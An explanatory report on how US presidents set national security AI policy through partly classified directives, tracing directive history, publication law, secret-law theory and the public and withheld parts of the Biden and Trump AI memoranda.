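# Democratic oversight of AI policy made through classified national security directives

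## What a national security directive is and who may read it

Presidents of the United States set part of the government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in national security directives, which are written instructions to the officials who run the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other departments with security work. The public can read some directives in full and others only in part, and only a small group of officials has seen the rest. Can voters and their elected representatives check AI rules that they may not read?

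The main American policy on military and intelligence uses of AI is now a national security directive. President Biden issued a memorandum on the subject in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Each provides for a secret annex. Presidents have issued national security directives since 1947, on subjects from nuclear weapons to Soviet emigration, and most of the evidence about who gets to read them comes from the record of those earlier directives.

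### How a directive comes about

The name for a national security directive changes with the President. A new title does not necessarily mean a new purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019).

| President | Name of the directive | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Truman, Eisenhower | National Security Council policy papers | NSC |
| Kennedy, Johnson | National Security Action Memoranda | NSAM |
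| Nixon, Ford | National Security Decision Memoranda | NSDM |
| Carter | Presidential Directives | PD |
| Reagan | National Security Decision Directives | NSDD |
| George H. W. Bush | National Security Directives | NSD |
| Clinton | Presidential Decision Directives | PDD |
| George W. Bush | National Security Presidential Directives | NSPD |
| Obama | Presidential Policy Directives | PPD |
| Trump, both terms | National Security Presidential Memoranda | NSPM |
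| Biden | National Security Memoranda | NSM |

Trump restarted the numbering in 2025, so two directives are now called NSPM-11. The newer one is the AI memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which keeps public lists of these documents, identifies the older one as a May 2018 order to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran.

Trump set the current drafting procedure on his first day back in office, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025). The National Security Council (NSC) is the President's cabinet-level forum on security matters. Work normally starts well below it, in a policy coordination committee where an NSC staff member chairs a group of officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank from the departments concerned. This committee writes up options, a committee of deputy secretaries checks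 the analysis, and then the department heads meet as the Principals Committee. If the principals all agree, they can settle a matter themselves, unless one of them thinks the President should see it. Disagreements go to the full council. Once the President decides, the national security advisor records the decision and sends it to the departments, and the coordination committees follow up on its implementation.

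Nobody from Congress attends these meetings. The national security advisor also controls the attendance list and can leave people off it for reasons that include "the need for secrecy on sensitive matters".

Presidents have gone around earlier versions of this formal procedure. Relyea (2003), in *Presidential Directives*, quotes a biographer of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, as saying that the most important decisions of those years bypassed both the bureaucracy and the formal memoranda. So even a complete set of directives would not record everything a President had ordered.

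Reagan required every directive in his series to carry its own number and his signature, according to the rule that opens the Reagan Library's *National Security Decision Directives (NSDDs)*. The numbers followed the order of issue and the NSC kept the originals, according to Michigan State University's *National Security Decision Directive*. Because the numbers are consecutive, a gap in the public list suggests to outsiders that a document is missing.

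A directive goes to the officials the President names at the top of it. The AI memorandum has fifteen addressees, all in the executive branch. Most people whose work a directive changes will never read it and instead work from the rules their own agency writes to carry it out.

A second memorandum of June 2026 shows how that works. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) covers the cybersecurity of national security systems, which are government information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. It contains few technical requirements itself. Trump gave the job of setting them to a committee whose four members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the National Security Agency (NSA). Every agency that runs such a system must comply with the committee's directives. The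 committee had 30 days to revise its procedures, 60 to publish a list of priorities and 90 to review all its existing policies. The NSA director can also issue emergency directives to an agency head. Owners and operators of the systems can read the resulting guidance on a shared portal, which is accessible on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks.

Someone who reads all of NSPM-12 therefore learns who makes the rules and by when, but not what the rules are. Those are in lower-level documents, some of which may be on a network the public cannot access. NSPM-11 works in much the same way. It gave the Defense Department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

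### How a directive differs from other kinds of law

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority from a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. Both can bind anyone in the country. Executive orders and national security directives come from the President alone and mostly tell officials how to do their jobs, but in practice they differ in who may read them.

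Congress set the publication rules in 1935, when it created the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the National Archives' *Federal Register Act*, proclamations and executive orders must be published there unless they lack "general applicability and legal effect" or bind only federal agencies and officials. Other documents must also be published if the President decides they have general applicability or an act of Congress requires it. A document that prescribes a penalty automatically counts as generally applicable.

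A directive to cabinet secretaries avoids nearly all of these publication requirements because it is not titled an executive order, binds only officials, and normally sets no penalty. The exception for orders that bind only officials would also cover a great many executive orders. Those are still published because the current regulation, in eCFR's *Documents required to be filed for public inspection and published*, covers every executive order in the numbered series. It also covers any other document the President submits for printing, so a President can choose to publish a directive.

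The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) found no substantive difference in legal force between the two. Randolph Moss, then acting head of the office that gives the executive branch its legal advice, wrote it in response to a question from President Clinton's counsel. He reasoned that legal force depends on the content of the President's decision, whatever the document is called. He cited a 1945 opinion in which the department had treated a letter from President Roosevelt on strategic materials as having the force of law.

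Because officials must obey a directive just as they must obey an executive order, a President can keep a binding instruction secret by issuing it as a directive instead of as an executive order, which would be published in the gazette.

Eight years earlier, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had taken a different view. In *The Use of Presidential Directives to Make and Implement U.S. Policy* (1992), GAO concluded that directives do not seem to rest on authority from Congress and "thus do not have the force and effect of law". But later in the report, it said it was unclear when, if ever, a directive could have such force.

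GAO and Moss probably disagree less than they seem to. GAO had not read the directives and was inferring their legal basis from a few summaries. Moss compared directives only with executive orders, many of which do not bind the public either. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Proclamations* offers a test consistent with both views, under which an executive order has the force of law if the President had valid authority for it and published it. By that test, a secret directive can bind an official, but there is little basis for saying it binds anyone else. This seems the safest reading, though Moss was advising the President and cited earlier Justice Department memoranda but no court decision.

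Not every presidential memorandum is binding. The Justice Department's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concluded that an undated four-page memorandum from President Johnson to the heads of departments bound no one, because Johnson had never issued it as a directive and nobody at the time had thought it had legal effect.

A directive that binds only officials can still affect the public, because officials deal with the public. One of George H.W. Bush's directives expanded the immigration programme for people leaving the Soviet Union. Another, NSD-53, set out how agencies would review the export licences that the Commerce Department issues to companies. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2010) lists it among its files. A person affected by such a directive can make little use of it in court. The AI memorandum ends, as presidential orders commonly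 do, with a clause stating that it gives no one a right to enforce it.

Moss also advised that a directive stays in force across a change of administration until a later President acts. George H. W. Bush signed NSD-42, on the security of government communications and information systems, on 5 July 1990. It remained in force until the White House rescinded it in NSPM-12, almost 36 years and six presidents later. Congress can repeal or defund a directive that rests on a statute, but the Congressional Research Service warns that a repeal may be unconstitutional where a President relies on powers that come directly from the Constitution.

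### Classification and the need to know

Presidents have built most of the classification system by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels according to the harm that disclosure could be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Access to some Top Secret material is restricted further. In NSPM-12 the White House refers to "TS/SCI", in which SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information. Officials divide this intelligence into compartments, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate admission to each one. Special access programs place similar restrictions on particular projects.

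The power to classify starts with the President, who designates the officials who may use it. Relyea mentions two such designations, from 1979 and 1982, that authorized the holders of certain posts to classify information as Top Secret.

A person needs more than a clearance to read a classified document. According to GAO's *Information Security* (1989), the agency must have found the person trustworthy, and access must be essential to an authorised government purpose. Officials call the second condition the need to know, and agencies could waive it for historians and former presidential appointees.

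The second condition, need to know, is usually the obstacle for a member of Congress. Members do not undergo the background check that officials do, because election stands in for it. But the executive branch generally decides what a member needs to know, and it can refuse access. If Congress presses, the President can claim executive privilege, the asserted right to keep internal advice and decisions from the other branches. Congress has given itself a stronger legal claim to one kind of document, the finding that a President must sign before a covert action. Relyea notes that the law requires each finding to be reported to the intelligence committees before the operation begins. GAO found no comparable routine for directives in either 1988 or 1992.

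Obama's order set 25 years as the default for declassifying records of historical value, with a list of exemptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, directives are declassified years or decades after the administration that issued them ends, if at all. The NSC declassifies them, and public copies then go to the National Archives. By then the officials responsible have generally left office, and voters can no longer hold them to account.

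### What the auditors counted

The best numbers on these directives still come from GAO's *The Use of Presidential Directives To Make and Implement U.S. Policy*, a study requested by Congress and published in December 1988. Most directives from before 1961 were public by then. Of the 1,042 that GAO could identify from 1961 onwards, the government had released 247, a little under a quarter.

The total is a minimum because no administration had a complete list of its directives, as GAO had already told Congress in August 1988, in testimony also called *The Use of Presidential Directives to Make and Implement U.S. Policy*. The figure looks about right. Relyea gives approximately 370 directives for Kennedy and Johnson, at least 318 for Nixon and Ford, at least 54 for Carter and at least 298 for Reagan up to August 1988, which comes to 1,040. This is only a partial check, because Relyea took the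 Carter and Reagan figures from GAO.

The auditors then read the 247 released directives and sorted them by what they did. They found that 116, or 47 percent, made policy in some sense: 81 established a policy, 69 directed agencies to implement one and 22 committed government resources, with many doing more than one of these things. Of those 116, 73 involved foreign policy (63 percent), 48 military matters (41 percent) and 26 domestic matters (22 percent). The summary of the August testimony gives these percentages as shares of all 247 directives, but they are correct only as shares of the 116 that made policy.

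It is hard to know how far this applies to the other 795 directives. The NSC chose what to release, and presumably released the more harmless documents first. The secret ones could be more military in content, make policy more often, or both, and GAO had no way to tell. GAO did establish that the NSC neither asked Congress for its views before issuing directives nor routinely told it afterwards. A bill before Congress at the time would have required the executive branch to register directives and disclose them to Congress.

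Three years later Representative John Conyers, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, asked GAO to review the directives of the first President Bush. This second review mostly describes GAO's failed attempts to get access. GAO notified the NSC on 29 July 1991 and had received no directives by the time it reported in January 1992. Conyers had separately asked for only the title, number and a summary of each directive. In a letter of 9 September 1991 the NSC repeated what it had said a year before, that it would advise the President to invoke executive privilege if Conyers persisted.

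The auditors knew that Bush had issued 51 directives by the autumn of 1990, but they saw unclassified summaries of only five, which had reached Congress through the agencies. Four set policy on Soviet immigration, space, sealift (the shipping of military supplies) and the security of government telecommunications. The fifth dealt with the organisation of the NSC. The telecommunications directive, NSD-42, lasted until 2026.

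GAO also asked staff from seven congressional committees, including the armed services and appropriations committees, whether they received directives. None received them regularly. Staff from three committees said they had learned of directives only when someone in the executive branch happened to cite one by number.

There is a case for the NSC's position. A title can reveal a good deal (one of Bush's directives was about the coming elections in Panama), and presidents need some room to give orders confidentially. But Conyers had asked for an index, and it is difficult to see how a committee can request a directive, or object to it, without knowing it exists. The NSC only threatened to claim privilege, and this was one administration, more than thirty years ago.

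### Four degrees of visibility

This report separates four degrees of visibility, according to how much the public can see at a given time, because the word "secret" is too broad to distinguish the cases in this record.

Some directives are fully public. Trump's January 2017 directive, *Organization of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council* (2017), appeared in the Federal Register, as executive orders do, so anyone can read, quote and criticise it.

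Others have a *public text with secret parts*. For example, the White House (2024) published the main text of Biden's AI memorandum and disclosed in its opening section that a classified annex covered further sensitive issues. This group also includes older directives that the government has released with passages blacked out. Readers know that something is missing and roughly where, so they can ask about it.

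The public may also know that a directive exists without being able to read it. FAS's *National Security Directives (NSD)* marks a February 1989 directive on the Panamanian elections as either never reviewed for release or withheld entirely, so the public has only its title and date. The FAS list for Trump's first term leaves the entries for numbers 6, 8 and 12 blank. A February 2019 order on protecting the American advantage in AI has a title and a date but no number.

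The remaining degree is *existence unknown*. Outsiders cannot, by definition, identify a current case, but past cases do turn up. When GAO reported in January 1992, it knew of 51 directives issued by Bush but could not say how many he had issued since. Relyea later found one numbered NSD-63, on background investigations for security clearances, dated 21 October 1991. About a dozen presidential directives had therefore come into force that Congress's auditors could not count.

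## Why a secret rule differs from a secret operation

A single directive can contain several kinds of secret, and some are much easier to defend than others. In a directive on strikes against suspected terrorists, the President might identify an informant, order a raid for a certain night and set the evidence that officers need before they may kill someone. The informant's name is a *secret fact*. The raid is a *secret operation*, one act by particular people. The evidence requirement is a *secret rule*, because it governs what officials may do in future cases.

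In *The New Era of Secret Law*, Goitein (2016) credits the distinction between secret law and secret fact to Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University. Rudesill's definition of secret law, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers any legal authority that officials must comply with and that the government classifies or otherwise withholds. Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, similarly defines it as a binding pronouncement that sets a standard for future conduct.

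A *secret interpretation of a public law* is harder to spot. Anyone can read the statute, but officials follow an unpublished interpretation of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal advice binds the executive branch, concluded in secret memoranda that the laws against torture did not stop interrogators from waterboarding Al Qaeda suspects. A citizen who read those laws would have misunderstood what the government allowed. A court's secret interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act misled readers in the same way about phone records.

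Even a published executive order may not be the rule that officials are following. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse read out part of an Office of Legal Counsel opinion under which a President who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived it". Goitein reports that the President need not disclose the change.

A directive can be hard to classify as a rule or an operation. Goitein describes one, classified until 2013, in which President Reagan authorised the CIA to support 500 Contra fighters in Nicaragua, plus 1,000 men trained by Argentina, on an initial budget of $19 million. Goitein treats it as a legal authority, but it looks closer to an operation because Reagan was approving one undertaking. If he had also specified which targets the fighters could attack, that part would have been a rule.

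Secret rules call for stricter treatment than secret operations, mostly because they last longer and cover more cases. A badly drafted rule about raids can cause mistakes for years after any single raid is over. Rules are also hard for officials to undo. When Jack Goldsmith took over OLC in 2003, he found the torture memoranda so poor that he withdrew two of them, a step Goitein calls unprecedented.

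Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction. Under his publicity test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not survive being made public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the test applies to the maxim rather than the act, which leaves room for secret acts. But because the test is hypothetical, a President who hid a decent rule would still pass it, so the case for publishing rules has to rest on democratic principles instead.

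### How much secret law there is

Goitein counted national security directives under four presidents. The Obama figures stop in 2016, when the count appeared.

| President | Directives | Public when issued | Partly public when issued | Still unavailable in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | 79 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Clinton | 75 | 6 | 9 | 38 |
| George W. Bush | 81 | 29 | 8 | 38 |
| Obama | 41 | 9 | 4 | 27 |

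Together, these presidents published 44 of their 276 directives, or 16 percent, when they issued them. Goitein concludes that presidents were issuing fewer directives but were no more open about them, since the public could read about a quarter of those issued up to the end of the Reagan years. That comparison is shaky because the older figure matches GAO's count, which included directives the government had released decades late, so we can't tell from it how many were public when issued.

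Other kinds of secret law exist too. OLC acknowledged that at least 74 of its opinions, memoranda and letters on national security from 2002 to 2009 were still entirely classified. Between 2004 and 2014, the United States made 807 secret agreements with other countries, 42 percent of all its international agreements. Congress also makes secret law. Rudesill found 124 provisions in 68 statutes since the late 1970s that purport to give classified text the status of law.

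These totals show that the government routinely withholds binding documents, but none of them is a count of secret rules in the sense used here. Some of the 807 agreements may be one-off arrangements, and some directives, like the one on Nicaragua, mainly approve an operation.

### The argument for publicity

Put as tightly as possible, the argument for publishing these rules runs:

1. The people who authorise a power must be able to know its limits.
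2. Some national security directives set those limits.
3. The government can usually disclose a limit without disclosing operations.
4. So the limit should be public.

Voters authorise power by electing the people who hold it. If they cannot find out what a President has allowed the army or the intelligence agencies to do, they cannot ask for a change or vote anyone out over it. Few voters would read a published directive, but the rest could rely on those few to complain. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Goitein quotes, argued that publication is worth the trouble "even if only one man in a hundred" bothers to look.

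An obvious objection is that representatives can know on the public's behalf, as they do with intelligence budgets that voters don't read. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999), as set out in *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), supports this objection by arguing that some policies stop working once people know about them, so the public can never consent to them directly. Thompson's solution is second-order publicity, in which the government keeps the secrets but publishes the rules about who may keep which secrets and why, so that citizens can consent to the practice without seeing it.

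This is a good defence of secret operations, but it works less well for secret rules. Consent to unseen strikes means something only if people know what sort of strikes they are consenting to, and the rule on strikes is where they would find out. If the rule is secret too, they are consenting to whatever the President decides. (Thompson did concede that for some policies even second-order publicity would ruin the policy.)

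Having representatives read the rules has also worked poorly in practice. None of the committees that GAO asked in 1992 regularly received directives. Goldsmith has argued that members who do get access have little reason to contest what they read. They cannot tell voters if they succeed, and if an attack follows, the public will hear that they had restricted the agencies.

Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, regards state secrecy as vital to national security but doubts that lawmakers and judges can police it, because they lack both the information and the ability to judge what harm a disclosure would do. He focuses on officials who leak rather than on publishing more. He would keep leaking illegal, since no single official can be sure which disclosures serve the public, and would excuse it only under set conditions. One condition concerns the exposure of real wrongdoing, according to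 Memex's *When are leaks legitimate?*. This condition seems a poor fit for secret rules, because a rule can be lawful and carefully made and still be one most voters would reject. An official who leaked such a rule would probably have exposed no wrongdoing.

Representatives can stand in for the public only if they receive the rules and voters can find out that they did. Rudesill's proposals would partly meet these conditions. Congress would see all secret law, and the Justice Department could post a notice whenever it issued a new secret opinion, so that citizens could ask Congress to review it (Scholars Strategy Network, 2016). Secret laws would lapse or become public after a short period, such as four years.

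Directives can limit the government's power over private citizens even when they instruct only officials. A limit on surveillance, for example, requires nothing of a citizen but determines whether somebody reads that citizen's messages. Still, the objection that directives merely manage officials has some merit. Fewer than half of the released directives that GAO read made policy, and presumably many of the others did little that voters would care about.

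Goitein describes a 1983 case that at first seemed to support the objection. Reagan's directive on leaks required employees to take polygraph tests during investigations, and required former employees who had once had access to highly classified information to submit their publications for review. The second requirement went beyond staff management, because former employees are private citizens and their books are for the public. The provisions became public through a Justice Department policy that October, and Congress quickly blocked them. The premise is only that *some* directives set limits, which seems safe to say.

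The hardest objection to disclosing a rule is that people who know exactly where a limit lies can game it. Suppose officers may act on an AI system's identification of a vehicle only if the system is at least 90 percent confident. An enemy who knows this number and has a similar system to practise on can keep adjusting a vehicle's appearance until the score drops below 90. Companies might similarly game the classified threshold for testing advanced AI models if they knew it.

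Goitein replies that this argument would also justify hiding rules that are already public. Congress has published the rules for criminal wiretaps and for foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States, and nobody in the intelligence agencies says it should have kept them secret. General rules do not contain names, dates or targets. In May 2013 President Obama classified his guidance on capturing and killing terrorist suspects abroad and released only a short fact sheet. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for the text, and the government released a redacted version in 2016 after nearly three years of litigation. Goitein saw nothing in it that a suspect could use to escape a drone strike.

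These examples make a stronger case for publishing standards than for publishing numerical thresholds. A suspect gains little from knowing that the police need a judge's permission to tap a phone, because the suspect cannot influence the judge. But a target can directly influence a detection score, so knowing the threshold could help them evade detection. The government could therefore publish who decides, what they must check, what they may never do and how many errors they will accept, while keeping the exact threshold secret. Goitein accepts that a rule could be detailed enough to reveal an operation, but she thinks such rules are rare and that officials with discretion to withhold them end up withholding much more.

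Publication could also push officials into giving advice by telephone instead of in writing. Some officials already blame freedom of information requests for a fall in the number of formal Office of Legal Counsel opinions. Goitein would deny legal force to unwritten advice. That might work for lawyers, whose clients want written protection against prosecution, but it is less clear that it would work for a President, who can give valid orders orally.

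The argument therefore still holds in a slightly weaker form. It supports making limits public as the normal practice, with exceptions for settings that a target could exploit. It offers almost no support for hiding a rule's existence.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished in 1988 between a shallow secret, where people know that someone is keeping something from them, and a deep secret, where they have no idea. For example, an employee can ask what happened in a closed meeting about her only if she knows the meeting took place.

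Pozen applied this to governments and treated it as a matter of degree. A government secret is deeper when fewer people know that it exists, when those people are all of one type, when they know less, and when they find out later. The type of person can matter more than the number. The White House told OLC not to show the torture memoranda to the State Department, whose lawyers would have objected strongly. Including even a few of those lawyers might well have changed the result.

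In these terms, a directive is a fairly shallow secret if its secret annex has been announced or its title is known but its text is withheld, and a deep one if nobody outside has heard of it. Pozen doubts that secret laws are often *very* deep, because a rule has no effect until someone tells the people who must apply it. A handful of people can carry out an operation, but people throughout a department have to read a rule that covers all of it. Officials who ran background investigations, for example, must have known about NSD-63, the 1991 directive on those investigations that Congress's auditors could not count.

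An announcement can also reveal less than it seems to. During the Second World War, the American government ran radiation experiments on human subjects. Hardly anyone could have guessed this, although people had notice in a sense, since everyone knew the government was keeping military secrets. Pozen uses the case to show that the depth of a secret depends on what people could reasonably expect. A one-line mention of a classified annex on "sensitive issues" could cover many things people would not expect.

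Deep secrecy has uses. Pozen's examples are a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, where even a vague hint would put people on guard, and a new virus that health officials do not yet understand, where a hint might cause panic. In both cases, officials keep an event secret for a time. It is harder to think of a standing rule that would stop working as soon as people learned it existed.

### What AI adds

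A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. Many AI systems are black boxes, and so are intelligence agencies to outsiders. In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, used the phrase "double black box" for military operations that outsiders already struggle to oversee and that now rely on algorithms whose predictions are hard to explain. She later made it the title of a book. Officials in an ordinary secret programme at least know why they acted, but with AI, as Deeks writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, even the people making the decisions cannot fully understand how they are made.

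This weakens the fallback that defenders of secrecy rely on, that insiders and a few members of Congress can check the agencies for everyone else. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) explains that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data that went into a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how much it did on its own, or whether analysts used AI to write a report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks points out that they may also have little wish to investigate, because both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

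Patel also sees a problem with Deeks's remedy, part of which is to copy the reporting rules for covert action. Those rules assume separate events that can be reported one at a time, but a system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. If nobody can review its decisions individually, the rule that officials set in advance matters more, and keeping that rule secret is worse.

Part of the rule may also end up in the software. If a directive requires "high confidence" and a contractor sets the system to flag anyone who scores above 0.8, the working threshold is 0.8, even though that number may not appear anywhere in the directive or its annex.

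Much of the problem is older than AI, however. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks illustrates how secrecy produces bad policy with the Gulf of Tonkin incident, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. If more officials and members of Congress had known the truth, Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority to use force.

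The opacity of an AI model does not justify keeping the rules for it secret. Directives are written in ordinary English, so a President can publish a limit on an AI system even if no one can explain the system's inner workings. Officials can count a model's mistakes without understanding them, so they can publish how many they will tolerate. The Defense Department already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, which Deeks considers a good example of the openness she wants. Patel is not optimistic that the agencies will follow it.

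### One rule at four degrees of visibility

Suppose the President adopts a rule that the military may strike a person whom an AI system has identified only after an officer confirms the identification with evidence from outside the system. The rule would let a commander who declares an urgent threat skip the confirmation. Most of the debate would be about that exception, but whether anyone could debate it depends on how the President issues the rule.

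| Visibility | Who could object to the exception | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Anyone, including voters, soldiers, allied governments and the engineers who build the system | From publication, perhaps before the first strike |
| Public text, exception in a secret annex | Officials who receive the annex, and any members of Congress allowed to read it | At once for them; for everyone else, after a leak or release |
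| Title known, text withheld | The same insiders, though anyone may ask for the text | Requests can start at once; informed objections wait for the text |
| Existence unknown | Only officials who receive the directive, and anyone they tell | At once for them; for outsiders, perhaps never |

Full publication would not solve every problem, because a public rule can still be vague. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Patel complains that it gives no guidance on what is appropriate. Anyone may object to such a rule, but it is hard to show that a commander has broken it. The imagined rule is easier to argue with because it requires a specific check.

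Publishing a safeguard while hiding its exception in a secret annex can leave the public worse informed than publishing only a title. People who read the public text would wrongly believe that an officer always confirms the target. If they had seen only the title, they would know that they hadn't seen the rules. Adding a sentence to the public text saying that exceptions exist would fix most of this without revealing anything about any strike.

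If the public knows only a directive's title, the wording affects whether anyone asks for the text. Reporters and committees would request "Confirmation of targets selected by AI" within days, but might never ask for "Military operations". Even with an informative title, release can still take years. The public also had a fact sheet on Obama's guidance on lethal force, but the text took more than three years to appear, when he had six months left in office.

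Now suppose that nobody outside the executive branch knows of the rule and a strike kills the wrong man. Congressional investigators find that no officer confirmed the identification. They would probably blame one officer's carelessness and recommend better training, because they have no reason to suspect that a President had permitted it. They might also ask why the system picked that man, and the officers may be unable to tell them. Publishing the rule would have explained why no officer confirmed the identification, but not why the system picked him.

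## The presidential AI memoranda: what is public and what is withheld

President Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, and President Trump's replacement for it, NSPM-11, share a basic design: a public main text, provision for a classified annex, and a closing statement that the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it. They differ more in their accompanying documents. Biden's White House also published a list of uses of AI that were off limits to agencies and the checks required before any risky use. Trump cancelled that list in June 2026 and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy, but three months after the deadline there was no public record of one.

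### What Biden published

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), mostly assigns tasks to 26 officials, from the Secretary of State to the director of the National Science Foundation. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contains the rules on how agencies could use AI. Those rules covered any AI that an agency used as part of a national security system.

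The framework banned nine uses. The table puts each one beside the closest wording in the public text of NSPM-11.

| Use banned by Biden's framework | Closest wording in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely for exercising their legal rights | Ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Ban on censoring free speech |
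| Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits | General duty to respect civil liberties and the Constitution |
| Inferring a person's emotions from their data, with narrow exceptions | None |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometrics alone | None |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | General duty to test AI systems |
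| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | None |
| Issuing intelligence reports based only on AI output without a warning | None |
| Removing humans from steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons | None |

Two of Biden's bans, on speech and discrimination, prohibited only what was already unlawful. Most of the others went further. The ban on unlabelled AI reports, for example, applied whether or not anyone broke a law. NSPM-11 has one ban that the framework lacked, on AI that would "embed ideological bias". "None" in the right-hand column does not necessarily mean the use is now allowed, because another law or policy may forbid it.

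The framework allowed other risky uses under certain conditions. It counted a use as *high impact* if AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, civil rights, national security or international norms. It presumed that seven kinds of activity were high impact, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight.

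An intelligence agency that wanted to buy a model to flag travellers as suspected terrorists would have had to write down the model's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and show that it suited the job better than the alternatives. If the vendor would not hand over the training data, the agency needed a description detailed enough to judge the data's quality. It then had to test the model in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone who had not helped to build it. It also had to look for groups of people on whom the model performed worse, train the model's operators and keep monitoring it. The agency was not supposed to use the model unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

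An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these checks for a particular system for up to a year at a time. One of the permitted reasons was broad enough to cover many cases, namely that a check would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to tell the department head and the national security advisor within three days. Department heads had to publish an unclassified count every year, but the public would have learned from it only the number of waivers and how many were still active. A fuller account had to go into the privacy reports sent to committees of Congress under a 2007 statute.

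Agencies also had to send the national security advisor an annual inventory of their high-impact uses, but they did not have to publish it. Department heads could ban more uses or add to the high-impact list. They had to publish their additions, except those they put in their own classified annexes, so the public lists could be incomplete.

Agencies had until 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office, to comply with the risk checks. The framework is therefore good evidence of what his officials promised, but not of what agencies did. It left autonomous weapons to a separate Defense Department directive, 3000.09.

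Biden's annex has never been public. NSM-25 names one subject in it, countering adversaries' use of AI that threatens national security, and the word "including" implies that there were others. The memorandum also required the heads of seven departments and offices to report to the President every year on their assigned tasks, including those in the annex, so the annex contained orders as well as any analysis of the threat. Outsiders cannot tell whether those orders were standing rules or individual operations. The annex may be declassified in 2049 under the 25-year default.

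### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House organised NSPM-11 around four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. *Adoption* means getting the most advanced commercial models to security staff "without delay". *Adaptation* means fitting commercial or open-source systems to agencies' needs, and building systems internally where commercial ones are unsuitable.

*Assurance* requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions are brief. A system is controllable, for instance, if officials can monitor its operation and take corrective action "as needed". The memorandum orders testing but sets no minimum level of performance. It also doesn't specify what an agency should do with a system that fails, whereas Biden's framework instructed agencies not to use such a system.

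The same pillar has the provision that matters most to AI companies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can stop the government from using an AI system that a mission depends on, disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether approval would permit only modifications or also shutdowns. The White House's *Fact Sheet*, published with the memorandum, applies it to both. A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally suspend a customer who breaks its terms. On the stricter reading, it could not suspend an agency's use of such a system at all, while on the looser one it would need the government's permission. Commentators generally connect the provision to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual limits on autonomous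 weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

To enforce these policies, Trump directed agency heads to terminate, as far as the law permits, their contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against any of the four pillars, including work done as a subcontractor. They may terminate "for default", which blames the company, or "for convenience", which does not. A company could therefore lose its contracts over "ideological bias" in a model as well as over a shutdown switch.

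Under Trump's memorandum, an agency head can grant an exception of up to a year that lets the agency keep a vendor if national security requires it. The agency head must report the exception in writing within 30 days to the White House advisers for national security and for science and technology. Biden's waivers instead let an agency skip a safety check on a system. Trump's memorandum does not require anyone to publish the number of exceptions.

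Under *accountability*, the memorandum bans the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, so the surveillance ban adds only the word "unauthorized". The effect of that word depends on who can authorise surveillance and whether the authorisation is public.

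Much of the detail was left to later documents. Five of them bear on oversight.

| Document | Who is responsible | Due in 2026 | Publication, according to NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Defense Secretary | 3 September | Not mentioned |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September | Not mentioned |
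| Classified annex | Nobody named | 3 September | Secret |
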